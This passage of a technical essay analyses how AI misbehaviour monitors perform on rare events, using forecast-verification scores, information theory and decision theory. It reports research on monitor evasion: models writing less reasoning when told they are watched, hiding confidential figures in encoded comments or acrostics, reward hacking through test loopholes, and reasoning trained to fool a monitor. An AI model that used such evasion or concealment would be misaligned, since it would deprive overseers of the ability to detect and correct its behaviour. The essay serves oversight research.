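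They demonstrated this with 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, made by the Met Office, Britain's weather service. They raised the amount of rain that counted as an event in steps, each time setting the forecast threshold so that as many events were forecast as observed. This is the same comparison as in the table of normal variables above. The detection rate and the threat score both fell as the events got rarer.

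Their solution was to measure how fast the detection rate falls. The extreme dependency score is:

$$\text{EDS} = \frac{\log p - \log d}{\log p + \log d}$$

The extreme dependency score (EDS) is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. As the event gets rarer, the detection rate shrinks as a power of the base rate. Stephenson and Ferro give the exponent as $(1-\text{EDS})/(1+\text{EDS})$ in *Verification of Extreme Weather*, which is the exponent in the tail result with EDS in place of $r$. If forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, EDS tends to their correlation as the event gets rarer.

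For the Met Office's forecasts, EDS settled at about 0.65, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.21. For a naive forecast that the next six hours would be like the last six, it settled at about 0.35, an exponent of 0.48. Each tenfold drop in the frequency of heavy rain therefore reduced the Met Office's detection rate by 38% and the naive forecast's by 67%, so the better system's advantage grew as the event became rarer.

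Stephenson and colleagues also considered whether the detection rate could level off above zero. This is possible in theory, but they reported that nobody had documented it for a weather forecasting system. That is a reason not to assume that an AI monitor's detection rate will hold for more extreme behaviour. However, weather forecasts predict future events, while most AI monitors judge what an agent has already done, which should be easier.

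EDS turned out to have problems too. It ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicts the event gets a perfect score. It also depends on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give an example in which EDS drops from 0.59 to 0.34 only because the event becomes more common, while the detection rate stays at 0.55 and the false-alarm rate at 0.05. They proposed replacing the base rate in the formula with the false-alarm rate:

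$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\log f - \log d}{\log f + \log d}$$

This extremal dependence index is 0.67 at both base rates. The threshold still has to be set so that there are as many alarms as events, because the index changes with the threshold. At the running monitor's usual threshold, which gives 1,009 alarms for 10 cases, the index is 0.97. If the monitor's score has the correlation of 0.85 that fits its performance, flagging only its 10 highest-scoring sessions would catch 2 of the 10 cases, and the index would be 0.76. That figure is unstable because there are so few hits. It would be 0.67 with one hit fewer and 0.82 with one more.

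Ferro and Stephenson distinguish two ways an event can become rarer. If the same kind of event happens less often, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate should stay the same. Both rates can change if the event is rarer because its definition is stricter, such as 20 millimetres of rain instead of 5, since the forecaster then has a different problem to solve. An AI company makes this second kind of change when its concern moves from minor to catastrophic misbehaviour. Its monitor's detection rate can change as a result, and the company can find out by how much only by testing the monitor on severe cases.

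### Monitors respond to proxies

So far we have modelled the monitor's score as severity plus noise. Real monitors respond to a proxy, something that tends to accompany the target behaviour and is easier to observe. For example, a deception probe is trained on examples of lying, and an easy way to get them is to instruct a model to lie. The probe then learns the pattern of activations that accompanies instructed lying. But the overseer is worried about a model that lies on its own initiative to conceal what it has done, which may produce a different pattern.

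If the score is related to the target only through the proxy, and the relations are linear, the correlations multiply. Suppose a probe's score correlates at 0.95 with instructed lying, which correlates at 0.9 with the lying that matters. The product is about 0.85, and under the normal model the 1,000 highest-scoring sessions contain 9 of the 10 worst cases. If the second correlation is only 0.63, the product is about 0.6, and those sessions contain 3 of the 10. A benchmark made of instructed lies, like any synthetic test set, measures only the first correlation, so it would show 0.95 in both cases.

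A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers, relies on a different proxy. It works to the extent that models write down the reasoning that leads them to misbehave, and some models do this more than others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this link was weaker in Astra, released in September 2026, than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a monitor answer questions about what each model had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task or whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw the reasoning alone, the actions and answers alone, or everything. It did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths when it saw the reasoning alone or everything, but better on Astra when it saw only the actions and answers.

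Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote very little or nothing before acting, which left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length, the gap largely closed on several tests but remained on two, including one of destructive actions. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described getting round the constraint. OpenAI did not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but either way the words the monitor relied on have become less common.

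The improvement from reading actions is smaller than it appears. In one test, both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in encoded comments that were easy to spot, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions. The monitor did better on Astra because Astra hid the figures less skilfully, and a later model might hide them better. In two other tests, OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to the monitor's mistakes on Sol, which in one test were just two missed violations.

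OpenAI's summary measure, g-mean², also provides little information about rare behaviour. In its basic form, it is the detection rate multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate. It has the advantage over phi that it doesn't depend on the base rate. But for the running monitor it is 0.899, and cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would raise it only to 0.900, even though precision in the million sessions would rise from 0.9% to 47%. The measure can show that a monitor no longer detects a model's misbehaviour, but not whether its alarms would be usable.

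### Mild and severe cases

A proxy can also track the target more or less closely in severe cases than in mild ones. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor that saw only actions, which resembles the case where dependence stays strong at the extreme. But some of the behaviour that worries overseers most leaves almost no trace in actions. If a model deliberately does badly on safety research or on a test of dangerous abilities, its actions look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability. Here the model's reasoning, the proxy that got weaker, may be the only one available.

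Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, found a link that disappeared in severe cases. They gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The tasks tempted the models to follow a planted hint, use a leaked answer, or let a user's age or other personal attribute bias a recommendation. A separate model, GPT-5, read each session and judged whether the model had misbehaved and how severely.

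When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% as many cases as GPT-5 had flagged. When the instructions said that reporting would count towards the model's evaluation, the figure rose to 147%. All of the increase was in mild cases. The models never reported misbehaviour as highly severe under any instructions, and they reported almost none as medium severity.

The models wrote these reports themselves, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an outside monitor. It also depends on GPT-5's judgement of severity, and in at least one case a model reported misbehaviour as mild when GPT-5 considered it highly severe. Still, an overseer who judged self-reports by their total number would have seen a large improvement and learned nothing from it about the severe cases.

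### When the monitored model changes

Companies replace their models every few months, and often keep the same monitor. Replacing the model can change the false-alarm rate, as it did when Abbasi and colleagues ran Meta's AlignmentCheck on two different models. This change is at least easy to notice, because the number of alarms changes too.

A fall in the detection rate is much harder to notice. Suppose a new model writes down less of its reasoning, and the running monitor's detection rate drops from 0.9 to 0.6 while its false-alarm rate stays at 0.001. Alarms in the million sessions fall from 1,009 to 1,006, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, while missed cases rise from 1 to 4. The probability that a session with no alarm contains the target behaviour rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 250,000, but an overseer still using the old detection rate would have no reason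 to suspect the change.

A model may also change its behaviour because it is being monitored. In one of OpenAI's tests, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, and it then occasionally escaped detection. OpenAI also tested how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

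This measures an ability, and most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the company told the model to evade. OpenAI also found that Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol did. The number of true alarms falls if a model misbehaves less, which lowers the base rate, or if it reveals less when it does misbehave, which lowers the detection rate. An overseer who sees fewer true alarms can't tell from the count alone which has happened.

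## How many bits does a monitor supply?

The base rate and a monitor's two error rates determine how much the monitor reduces the overseer's uncertainty on average. Information theory measures this reduction in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty as average surprise. If something had probability $q$, learning that it happened is a surprise of $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of a half, 2 bits for a quarter and 3 bits for an eighth. Before the overseer looks at the monitor's output, the entropy of a session is:

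$$H(T) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

In the running example, learning that a session contains the target behaviour gives the overseer 16.6 bits of information, and learning that it is harmless gives 0.000014 bits. The average is only about 0.00018 bits per session because the overseer is already almost sure that any given session is harmless. Over the million sessions, this adds up to 181 bits, so an efficient code could record which sessions were harmful in about 23 bytes.

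The uncertainty that remains once the overseer has seen the output is the conditional entropy, $H(T \mid A)$. It is the average of the entropy after an alarm and the entropy after silence, with each weighted by how often it happens. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(T;A) = H(T) - H(T \mid A)$$

The table gives the totals for the million sessions:

| | Sessions | Bits of uncertainty before | Bits of uncertainty after |
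|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,009 | 0.2 | 74.2 |
| Silence | 998,991 | 180.3 | 21.4 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 180.5 | 95.6 |

The monitor removes 85 of the 181 bits, or about 0.000085 bits per session. Its detection capability, the mutual information divided by the original entropy, is therefore 0.47.

### Why this fits with a precision of 0.9%

A monitor can remove almost half of the uncertainty even when most of its alarms are false, because all of the reduction comes from sessions without an alarm, which precision doesn't measure. An alarm raises the probability of dangerous behaviour in a session from 0.001% to 0.9%, which makes the overseer about 400 times more uncertain about that session. Sessions with an alarm therefore account for 74 of the 96 bits of uncertainty that remain.

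We get the same total by treating the overseer as searching for the 10 cases. The monitor puts nine of them in a pile of 1,009 sessions instead of a million, which shortens the search for each by about 9.8 bits. The missed case is in the other pile, where each session is ten times less likely to be a case than before, so the search for it is 3.3 bits longer. The net reduction is nine times 9.8 bits, minus 3.3 bits, or about 85 bits. This is a large part of the search, and reviewers have to do the rest.

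The monitor for agents that cheat in a quarter of all sessions has a precision of 60%, but it removes only 0.30 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty per session, a detection capability of 0.36. It supplies about 3,500 times as many bits per session as the running monitor but removes a smaller share of the overseer's uncertainty.

### Bits per case

When the behaviour is rare, a simpler formula gives nearly the same mutual information. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of the monitor's output when the target behaviour is present and $P_0$ its distribution when the behaviour is absent. The divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in sessions with the behaviour:

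$$D(P_1 \| P_0) = d\log_2\frac{d}{f} + (1-d)\log_2\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

An alarm from the running monitor has a likelihood ratio of 900, or 9.8 bits, and happens in 90% of cases. Silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, or −3.3 bits, and happens in the other 10%. The average is 8.5 bits per case.

To get from here to mutual information, let $P$ be the monitor's output over all sessions, a mixture of $p$ parts $P_1$ and $1-p$ parts $P_0$. Mutual information is the average divergence of the two distributions from this mixture:

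$$I(T;A) = p\,D(P_1 \| P) + (1-p)\,D(P_0 \| P)$$

Regrouping the logarithms turns this into:

$$I(T;A) = p\,D(P_1 \| P_0) - D(P \| P_0)$$

If the behaviour is rare, the mixture $P$ is almost the same as $P_0$. The divergence between two nearly equal distributions is proportional to the square of their difference, so the last term shrinks with $p^2$ while the first shrinks only with $p$. This leaves $I \approx p\,D(P_1 \| P_0)$. For the running monitor, this approximation is too high by less than 0.1%. It fails once true alarms are not much rarer than false ones. With no false alarms, the divergence would be infinite, but mutual information cannot exceed the original entropy.

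Benish's measure for a single result, the distance between the old belief and the new one, is also a Kullback-Leibler divergence. By that measure, the 1,009 alarms supply 75 of the 85 bits and the silences supply 10. If we measure the reduction in uncertainty instead, the alarms supply −74 bits and the silences 159. The two measures always give the same total, though they assign different values to each result.

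For small $p$, the entropy is close to $p\,(\log_2(1/p) + 1.44)$. Dividing the approximate mutual information by this removes the leading $p$:

$$\text{detection capability} \approx \frac{D(P_1 \| P_0)}{\log_2(1/p) + 1.44}$$

The table shows exact values for the running monitor at different base rates:

| Base rate | Bits per million sessions | Detection capability | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
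| 1 in 100 | 64,700 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,040 | 0.70 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 844 | 0.57 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85 | 0.47 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.009% |

The bits per session fall in proportion to the base rate, while detection capability falls only with the logarithm of the base rate. From the top row to the bottom, precision drops by a factor of ten thousand, but detection capability drops by only a little more than half. A monitor can therefore have a respectable detection capability and still raise more alarms than a review team can handle.

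The divergence doesn't depend on the base rate, so a developer can calculate it from a balanced benchmark, as long as the benchmark measures the false-alarm rate accurately.

### False alarms, misses and detection capability

Gu, Fogla and colleagues introduced detection capability, as $C_{ID}$, in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (2006). People who tuned intrusion detectors had several measures, such as the two error rates and precision, but no objective way to combine them, so Gu and colleagues proposed this ratio. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for an uninformative one.

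Gu and colleagues also considered other denominators. Dividing by the entropy of the alarms would give the running monitor only 0.007, because nearly all the variation in its alarms is unrelated to the target behaviour. They rejected that version because it barely changes when a detector misses more attacks.

Their main example has a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detector that misses 10% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on 10% of normal events. This detector has a detection capability of 0.14. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold raises that to 0.31, while the same cut to the miss rate raises it only to 0.18. The rare-event formula gives the same three values, using divergences of 2.5, 5.5 and 3.2 bits per case.

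The formula also explains why cutting false alarms helps more than cutting misses. Each tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate adds 3.3 bits for every case the monitor detects, as long as false alarms still far outnumber true ones. Cutting misses can't add much, because a detector that catches everything with a false-alarm rate of 10% still supplies only 3.3 bits per case. The gap is smaller for the running monitor, which starts with far fewer false alarms. A tenfold cut in false alarms raises its detection capability from 0.47 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a tenfold cut in misses.

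The detector with fewer false alarms doesn't always have the higher detection capability. Gu and colleagues compare two detectors at the same base rate. The first misses 1% of intrusions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and the second misses 30% and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The second has higher precision (0.70% against 0.49%), but the first has higher detection capability (0.49 against 0.34). In a million sessions with 10 cases, the first would on average find 2.9 more cases and raise 1,000 more false alarms.

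Any single score has to trade missed cases against false alarms at some rate. For the monitor in the running example, detection capability would stay the same if the monitor also caught the tenth case but raised almost 1,800 more false alarms. This rate comes from the logarithms alone, so Gu and colleagues see their measure as a complement to cost-based analysis.

Gu and colleagues also used detection capability to choose thresholds. One detector, PAYL, looks for unusual patterns of bytes in web traffic. As they lowered its threshold, the ROC curve kept rising slowly, but detection capability peaked at only 0.033, with a detection rate of 10.6% and a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. Snort, a detector that looks for known attack patterns, scored 0.008 on the same traffic, so they judged PAYL the better detector.

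That verdict is debatable. PAYL detected nine times as many attack packets, but its false-alarm rate was about 1,000 times higher. At the base rate in the test, about 15% of Snort's alarms would be true and only 0.15% of PAYL's. An analyst who could check only a few alarms would be better off with Snort. The test also put Snort at a disadvantage, because the attacks came from a tool that tried to evade it.

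### What the input contains and what a threshold discards

No monitor can supply more information about the target behaviour than its input contains. If two sessions have identical transcripts, a monitor that reads only the transcript has to treat them alike, however capable it is. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory that a step depending only on the previous step's output can preserve or lose information about the truth but cannot add any.

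Gu, Fogla and colleagues applied this to detectors in *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Intrusion Detection Systems*. They split a detector into a step that turns raw data into features and a step that classifies the features. Detection capability equals the share of the original uncertainty that the features could resolve, minus the share that the classifier loses. A developer can use this to see which step to improve, since a better classifier can't make up for uninformative features.

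However, their measure of the features is flawed because it only sorts feature values into three groups: those that only normal data produce, those that only attacks produce, and those that both can produce. If every value falls in the last group, the measure is zero, even though a classifier can still learn from values that are more common in attacks. Most signs of misbehaviour by an AI agent are like this, occurring in normal behaviour too but less often. The upper limit holds if one calculates it from the full features instead of the three groups.

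A threshold loses information because it treats a score just above it the same as the highest possible score. Suppose 15 of the running monitor's 1,009 alarms have a very high score, and 5 of these are true. The other 994 include the remaining 4 true alarms. An overseer who sees the scores gets 108 bits from the million sessions instead of 85, and detection capability rises from 0.47 to 0.60. In practice, the overseer can read the 15 high-scoring sessions first, a third of which contain the target behaviour. A company should pass on the score along with the alarm.

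### Information in written reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, applied these ideas to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the reasoning with the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. If $I$ is the mutual information between the reasoning and the target behaviour, given the prompt, the gain in accuracy can't exceed:

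$$\sqrt{2I}$$

Here $I$ is in nats, the unit that comes from natural logarithms, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits.

The gain in accuracy from one piece of reasoning is at most the total absolute change it makes to the probabilities of the possible answers. By Pinsker's inequality, this total is at most the square root of twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. Averaging that divergence over all the reasoning the model might write gives the mutual information. Since an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, the average gain is at most the square root of twice the mutual information.

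Reasoning that carries no information about the behaviour therefore can't help a monitor, but carrying information doesn't guarantee that it will help. For rare behaviour, the bound is also a poor guide to the actual gain. The running monitor supplies 0.000059 nats per session, for which the bound allows an accuracy gain of up to 1.1 percentage points. But an overseer who always answers "no" is wrong in only 0.001% of sessions, so no monitor could improve accuracy by more than 0.001 points, which is about 1,100 times less than the bound allows. The bound falls with the square root of the base rate, while the possible gain falls with the base rate itself, so the ratio between them grows tenfold whenever the behaviour becomes 100 times rarer.

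The running monitor's actual gain in accuracy is zero, because most of its alarms are false. Accuracy does not reflect that the monitor removes 47% of the uncertainty and narrows the search to 1,009 sessions.

Anwar and colleagues also calculate the minimum information that a given accuracy requires. For a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits, 90% requires 0.53 and 99% requires 0.92. If the behaviour occurs in 1 of 100,000 sessions, 99.999% accuracy requires no information, because a monitor can reach it by always answering "no".

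### Two ways a monitor falls short

A real monitor is less accurate than the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the difference to two errors. The information gap is the monitor's failure to predict from the reasoning what the model will do. The elicitation error is the extent to which the monitor would still fail to recognise the behaviour if it knew what the model did. Each is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the monitor's. The loss of accuracy is at most the square root of twice their sum, but this limit is again loose for rare behaviour.

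A more capable monitor or better instructions can reduce the elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be larger than the information gap today. The information gap becomes serious if a model writes in a private code. The model itself can then be the best monitor, because it can predict how its own words will affect its actions.

Reasoning can also be more useful to a monitor than the output, even though it contains less information. Whether a program cheats on its tests depends only on the program and the task, so the reasoning can't contain more information about this than they do. But a weak monitor may miss the trick in the code and still understand a sentence that describes it. Mutual information counts everything a reader with unlimited computing power could extract, so it can overstate how useful an input is to a real monitor that has trouble reading it.

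### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues then tested whether training can make reasoning more informative. They trained Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters on three tasks, each with a loophole. In the coding task, a program could pass by memorising the answers to two visible tests. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the checker accepted any statement that compiled, even a trivial one. Another Qwen model read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the trained model was exploiting the loophole, which researchers call hacking.

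One group of models got a reward only for passing the task. A second group also got a reward when the monitor judged its reasoning honest. A third group got both rewards, plus one for informative reasoning. This last reward was calculated by comparing an output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability across 16 samples of reasoning for the same prompt. It requires no labels showing which outputs are hacks.

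The table shows the results at the end of training. The last column is the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything, calculated from the hacking rate.

| Task | Rewards | Hacking rate | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 96% | 92% | 4% |
| Coding | Task and monitor | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| Coding | All three | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Maths | Task only | 99% | 32% | 1% |
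| Maths | Task and monitor | 97% | 6% | 3% |
| Maths | All three | 1% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean | Task only | 85% | 16% | 15% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Lean | All three | 26% | 51% | 74% |

The reward for informative reasoning greatly reduced hacking compared with the second group. Genuine solutions rose from 25% to 71% in coding, from 1% to 19% in maths and from 1% to 23% in Lean. In maths and Lean, the monitor also became much less accurate during training when nothing rewarded the models for fooling it. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole.

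The higher accuracy in the third group could come almost entirely from the fall in hacking, so it doesn't establish Anwar and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning stayed easy to monitor. In coding, the accuracy of a monitor that never flagged anything would have risen from 28% to 88%, almost exactly as the real monitor's did. In maths and Lean, such a monitor would have been more accurate than the real one in the third group. Separate detection and false-alarm rates would have settled the question.

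Another experiment shows that a model's reasoning can contain information that the monitor can't read. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for solving equations while convincing the monitor that it would get them wrong, and added the reward for informative reasoning. In one of five runs, the model gave up on deception and explained its steps clearly. In three, it partly fooled the monitor. In the remaining run, it mostly failed the task and wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow, yet this run had by far the highest estimate of mutual information. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so it counts information that only the model can read.

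For rare behaviour, the reward is also a very indirect incentive to reveal that behaviour. The information that the reasoning carries about the output is partly about the target behaviour and partly about everything else. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the first part can't exceed 0.00018 bits on average. The total can be several bits, and an estimate from 16 samples can reach 4 bits. A model could therefore earn nearly the full reward without revealing anything about the target behaviour.

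### Training on the least informative cases

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues address a related weakness in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a later paper with some of the same authors. Average mutual information can rise because informative reasoning becomes even more informative, while the least informative cases stay the same. They therefore cap the reward at the 75th percentile for each prompt, so a model gains nothing by improving the top quarter further.

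The training also limits how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, as measured by the chi-squared divergence, another distance between distributions. This makes it harder for the model to give its words new, private meanings, as in the equation experiment. The training uses no labels and no feedback from a monitor.

In one test, researchers first trained a large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to shorten its reasoning, which made the reasoning less complete. A second model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was. On difficult science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost quality on average and 61% for the worst of four attempts at each question, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% on average.

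Training on the least informative cases gave better mean and worst-attempt scores than training on the average in all 12 comparisons, but the advantage was small. On the science questions, the largest difference for the worst attempt was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 4, and for models that had not first learned to shorten their reasoning, it was within the margin of error. The scores also don't fit the recovery figures, since one retrained model scored 3.465, below the 3.480 reported for it before the new training. The differences between the two methods are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

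The worst of four attempts is still far from the worst of 100,000. The models in the coding test below learned from groups of eight attempts at each prompt, so a target behaviour that occurred once in 100,000 attempts would appear in only about one group in 12,500. The method can make uninformative reasoning less common, but it can't give special weight to dangerous acts that training almost never produces.

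The coding test reports detection and false-alarm rates separately, which makes it possible to calculate bits per case. It started from a model that hacked in 86% of attempts and hid this well. These are the averages over several training runs:

| Model | Hacking rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bits per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
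| Without the limit on outputs | 11% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.41 |
| With the limit on outputs | 27% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.83 |

Before the new training, the monitor flagged honest attempts more often than hacks. Training with the limit gave a lower detection rate than training without it, but twice as many bits per case, because the false-alarm rate was much lower. It also produced more genuine solutions (49% against 21%).

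Other tests gave similar results. Anwar and colleagues trained a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. The share of conversations about defective products in which it denied the defect fell from 56% to 25%, and the share of those denials that the monitor caught rose from 40% to 93%. On three sets of harmful requests, two language-model monitors and a probe all became better at predicting whether another model's answer would be unsafe. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, so a monitor that never flags anything scores 50%. On one set, the probe's score rose from 71% to 80%.

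These are improvements in how much the reasoning reveals, but from a low starting level. If hacking occurred in 1 of 100,000 sessions, the coding monitor's 0.83 bits per case would remove only about 5% of the uncertainty, compared with 47% for the running monitor.

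## When does a monitor improve the overseer's decisions?

A monitor's value depends on how much its output improves the overseer's decisions. The expected improvement is called the value of information. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed this concept for statistical samples in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Howard argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that how much an uncertainty matters depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities.

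A monitor's signal has value only if some possible result would change the overseer's decision. Leaving aside the cost of running the monitor, this value is never negative for an overseer who chooses well, because they can always ignore the signal. It is at most the value of perfect knowledge, which Howard called clairvoyance.

### When to act on an alarm

The overseer should investigate a session when the probability that it contains the target behaviour, multiplied by the loss that investigating would then avert, exceeds the cost of investigating. After an alarm, that probability is the monitor's precision. For example, if investigating costs $50 and averts the whole loss when the behaviour is present, the overseer should investigate an alarm when precision times the loss exceeds $50. Reviewers who overlook real cases avert less of the loss.

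Let $L$ be the loss from one case, $c$ the cost of an investigation and $a$ the share of sessions with an alarm. If the overseer would investigate nothing without the monitor, and investigates every alarm with it, the monitor's value per session is:

$$V = p\,d\,L - a\,c$$

If each missed case causes a loss of $1,000,000, catching 9 cases in a million sessions saves $9.00 per session. The 1,009 investigations cost $0.05 per session, so the monitor is worth $8.95 per session. Perfect knowledge would be worth $10.00 per session, because the overseer would investigate only the 10 real cases.

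The table repeats the calculation for other losses. The second and third columns show which sessions the overseer should investigate.

| Loss per case | Without the monitor | With the monitor | Value of the monitor per session | Value of perfect knowledge per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | None | None | $0 | $0.05 |
| $10,000 | None | Alarms | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| $1,000,000 | None | Alarms | $8.95 | $10.00 |
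| $5,000,000 | None or all | Alarms | $44.95 | $50.00 |
| $20,000,000 | All | Alarms | $29.95 | $50.00 |
| $100,000,000 | All | All | $0 | $50.00 |

The monitor supplies 85 bits per million sessions in every row, but it improves the overseer's decisions only when the loss is between about $5,600 and about $50 million. At a loss of $5,000, investigating an alarm costs $50 and averts an expected loss of $44.60, so the overseer should ignore the alarms. Above about $50 million, the overseer should investigate every session, because even a session without an alarm has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of containing the target behaviour.

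The monitor is useful between these two limits. The upper limit is about 8,900 times the lower, and this ratio equals the probability of the target behaviour after an alarm divided by its probability after silence. The monitor's value peaks at $5 million, where an overseer without it would be undecided between investigating everything and investigating nothing.

The upper limit applies only if the company can investigate every session. If its reviewers can read only 1,009 of the million, they will find 9 cases with the monitor and 0.01 without it. At a loss of $100 million per case, the monitor is then worth about $899 a session instead of nothing. Few companies could have people read all their agents' transcripts, so the lower limit matters more in practice.

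The cost of running the monitor has to be subtracted from these values. If the loss is $10,000, a language-model monitor that costs more than 4 cents a session isn't worth running, though a probe with the same error rates might be.

### Where to set the threshold

So far the monitor has had a fixed threshold. An overseer who can adjust it should keep lowering it as long as the newly flagged sessions are worth investigating, meaning that their probability of containing the target behaviour is above $c/L$. At a loss of $1,000,000, $c/L$ is 1 in 20,000.

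Suppose that a lower threshold would raise the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.95 and the false-alarm rate from 0.001 to 0.01. The overseer would have to investigate 9,000 more sessions per million, at a cost of $450,000, and would find half a case more on average, worth $500,000. The lower threshold would be slightly better, even though it would reduce precision from 0.9% to less than 0.1%. The choice depends only on the sessions that the change would add, so the overseer can't set the threshold from the precision of all alarms together.

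Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, choose thresholds in this way. They express all costs in units of one response to a false alarm, and write $C$ for the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion. Correct responses cost nothing. In the notation used here, the expected cost per session is:

$$\min\{C\,p\,(1-d),\ (1-p)(1-f)\} + \min\{C\,p\,d,\ (1-p)f\}$$

The first term covers sessions without an alarm, and the second covers sessions with one. In each case, the overseer either responds or doesn't, whichever has the smaller expected loss. Ulvila and Gaffney thus allow for an overseer who ignores alarms, or who responds even when there are none.

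They apply the formula to a detector similar to one from Columbia University in a 1998 test, with $C$ at 500. If fewer than 1 session in about 15 million is an intrusion, the administrator should never respond. If more than 1 in about 140 is, the administrator should treat every session as an intrusion. Between those rates, the best threshold gets lower as intrusions become more common. The test had 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions. At that base rate, the best of the detector's five thresholds has a detection rate of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 0.00015. The expected loss is then 0.009 per session, compared with 0.033 for an administrator with no detector.

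An overseer who doesn't want to estimate the harm from misses and false alarms can set a maximum false-alarm rate and choose the rule that detects the most bad sessions within that limit. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved that the best rule is to flag the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios until the false-alarm rate reaches the limit. Any other rule with the same false-alarm rate would replace some of those outputs with ones that are less common in bad sessions relative to good ones, and so would detect less.

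The Neyman-Pearson rule doesn't require the base rate or the loss, but choosing a false-alarm limit implies assumptions about them. In the example above, an overseer who insists on a false-alarm rate of 0.001 accepts catching half a case fewer per million sessions to save $450,000. That makes sense only if a case costs less than about $900,000. The rule also requires likelihood ratios, which a monitor's score may not follow. If harmless security tests often score 9 out of 10 and real thefts usually score 8, a threshold on the score isn't the best rule.

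A third approach is to read the highest-scoring sessions until the review budget runs out. For rare behaviour, this is nearly the same as fixing the false-alarm rate, because almost all alarms are false. The two approaches differ when a new model produces more transcripts that look suspicious. A fixed threshold then gives the reviewers more work, while a fixed budget keeps the work constant but raises the threshold, which can lower the detection rate without anyone noticing.

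A company can check whether its budget is large enough by looking at the last sessions its reviewers reach. If each of those sessions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the target behaviour, and a case costs $1,000,000, one more $50 review would avert an expected loss of $1,000, so the company should hire more reviewers.

### When one monitor is better for every overseer

The best threshold depends on the base rate and how bad each kind of error is, but sometimes one monitor is at least as good as another for every overseer. For example, an overseer who ignores a random third of the running monitor's alarms effectively has a monitor with a detection rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.00067. No one with the running monitor could gain by exchanging it for that one, since they can already imitate it.

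Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved that the reverse also holds. If one monitor is at least as good as another for every overseer, whatever the base rate and the costs, then it is possible to reproduce the other's output by adding noise to the first one's. When the target is a yes-or-no matter, this is the same as saying that the first monitor's ROC curve is nowhere below the second's. (The curves here include the straight lines between neighbouring thresholds, which an overseer can reach by switching between the two at random.)

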